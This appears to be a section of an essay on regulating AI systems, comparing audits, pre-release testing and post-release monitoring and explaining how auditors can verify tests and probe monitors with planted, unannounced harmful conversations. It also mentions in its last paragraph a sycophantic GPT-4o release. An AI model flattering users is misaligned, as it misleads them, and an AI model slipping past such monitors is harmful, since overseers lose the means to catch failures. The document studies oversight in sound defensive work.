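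Coglianese and Lazer argued that the best type of regulation depends on how much companies differ and how easily the regulator can measure results. If companies are alike, one prescribed method may suit them all. If results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a target and let each company decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation is most useful when companies differ and results are hard to measure.

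By this reasoning, performance rules suit the screener's selection rates. A regulator can set a limit on the impact ratio and let the employer decide how to meet it, although the regulator would still need some check that the employer isn't rejecting qualified men to improve the ratio. Prescribing a method would be a poor choice even here, because a training technique that helps one employer's screener may do nothing for another's.

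The assistant fits the conditions for management-based regulation. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects others only while somebody holds it. California's SB 53 follows a similar idea. In the "trust but verify" approach that Singer and colleagues describe, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies have the power to verify their claims.

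The weakness of this approach is that someone must be able to tell a good plan from a well-written one. Regulators choose it because results are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to know whether the plans work. Illinois leaves verification mostly to auditors, who will face the same difficulty. They can confirm that a developer ran the tests in its plan, but they may have no accepted standard for judging whether those were the right tests. I would therefore keep a few performance rules where measurement is possible, even for the assistant, such as a limit on how often it complies with a defined set of dangerous requests.

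### The three instruments side by side

| | Audit | Pre-deployment testing | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | On a given date, often once a year | Before each release | Continuously after release |
| Knowledge needed | Which harms to look for, how to measure them and which cases to sample | How people will use the system and what standard it must meet | What normal behaviour looks like and which changes matter |
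| Burden of proof | Often on the auditor to show a violation | On the developer, if release depends on a pass | In practice, on whoever wants to restrict a system already in use |
| Independence | Potentially high, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor | Usually low, because developers run most tests | Usually low, because the company holds the records, though outsiders can report incidents |
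| Typical error | Passing a system that causes an unlisted harm or changes after the audit | Passing a system that people then use differently, or blocking a sound one | Raising false alarms, or noticing harm late |
| Power to act | None, unless a regulator, customer or court responds | High, if a failed test stops the release | High, if someone can quickly restrict or withdraw the system |

Each entry describes the usual arrangement, which a law can change. A regulator could make a licence depend on an audit, which would let the auditor's verdict block a release, as a failed release test does. It could also appoint outsiders to run the tests or receive the monitoring data directly. The errors are harder to remove by law, because they come mostly from when each examination happens and what the examiner can see then.

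For the CV screener, monitoring offers the most information for the least money, and testing a new version on old CVs takes perhaps an afternoon. But an applicant has no reason to trust either result, since the employer could stop counting when the figures look bad. A yearly audit by someone the employer didn't choose gives applicants a reason to trust the results. If the city could require only one of the three, an audit with access to the full log of decisions would probably be the best choice, because the auditor could use the log to calculate each month's gap later.

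For the assistant, by contrast, tests for dangerous abilities have to come first, because its worst possible harms could happen too fast for monitoring to stop them. Monitoring then covers the far larger number of ordinary failures, which depend on what people ask. A yearly audit of the assistant's behaviour would add little, because the developer may have replaced the audited version before the report appeared. An audit of the developer would remain relevant for longer, since its procedures for testing and monitoring change less often than its models.

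### Auditing the tests and the monitors

An auditor can check a release test by repeating part of it. If the developer reports results for 20,000 tasks, the auditor can pick 300 at random, score the saved answers again and compare the scores. If all 300 match, the rule of three implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of the reported scores are wrong by the auditor's standard. The auditor should also rerun some of the tasks, in case the saved answers came from a different version of the system. Finally, the auditor should look for a dated record showing that the developer set the pass mark before seeing the results, because a pass mark set afterwards can be chosen to ensure that the system passes.

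The auditor also needs to know about tests that the developer ran but did not report. A developer could run ten sets of tasks and report only the three with the best results. Records of computer use can help, because a large test leaves traces even if the developer does not report it.

An auditor can test a monitor by planting failures. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer occasionally creates a problem in secret to see whether the person on watch reports it. Similarly, an auditor could have actors lead the assistant into giving a harmful answer in 60 conversations, in a setting where nobody can act on the answers, and count how many conversations trigger an alarm. If all 60 do, the auditor can use the rule of three to rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent for conversations of that kind.

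The planted conversations must resemble real ones, because an actor's clumsy request for bomb-making instructions may be much easier to detect than a month of subtly bad financial advice. The developer's staff shouldn't know which conversations the auditor planted, for the same reason that the repeat measurements in Gujarat were unannounced. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods.

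An alarm is useful only if someone responds. The auditor can take 30 of last quarter's alarms at random and find out who read each one, how long that took, what they decided and whether the repair worked. If six of the 30 have no recorded response, the developer has a serious problem, however accurate its monitor is. The auditor should also compare the log with an independent count. If the CV screener's log contains 1,800 decisions but the employer's mail server received 2,100 applications, someone needs to explain the missing 300.

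These checks require records that the company can't secretly change and enough access for the auditor to choose the samples. The auditor doesn't have to predict everything the assistant might do. However, the checks can't fix a badly chosen test. To catch the sycophantic GPT-4o, an auditor would have had to read what OpenAI's experts said before the release and ask why no test measured what worried them.
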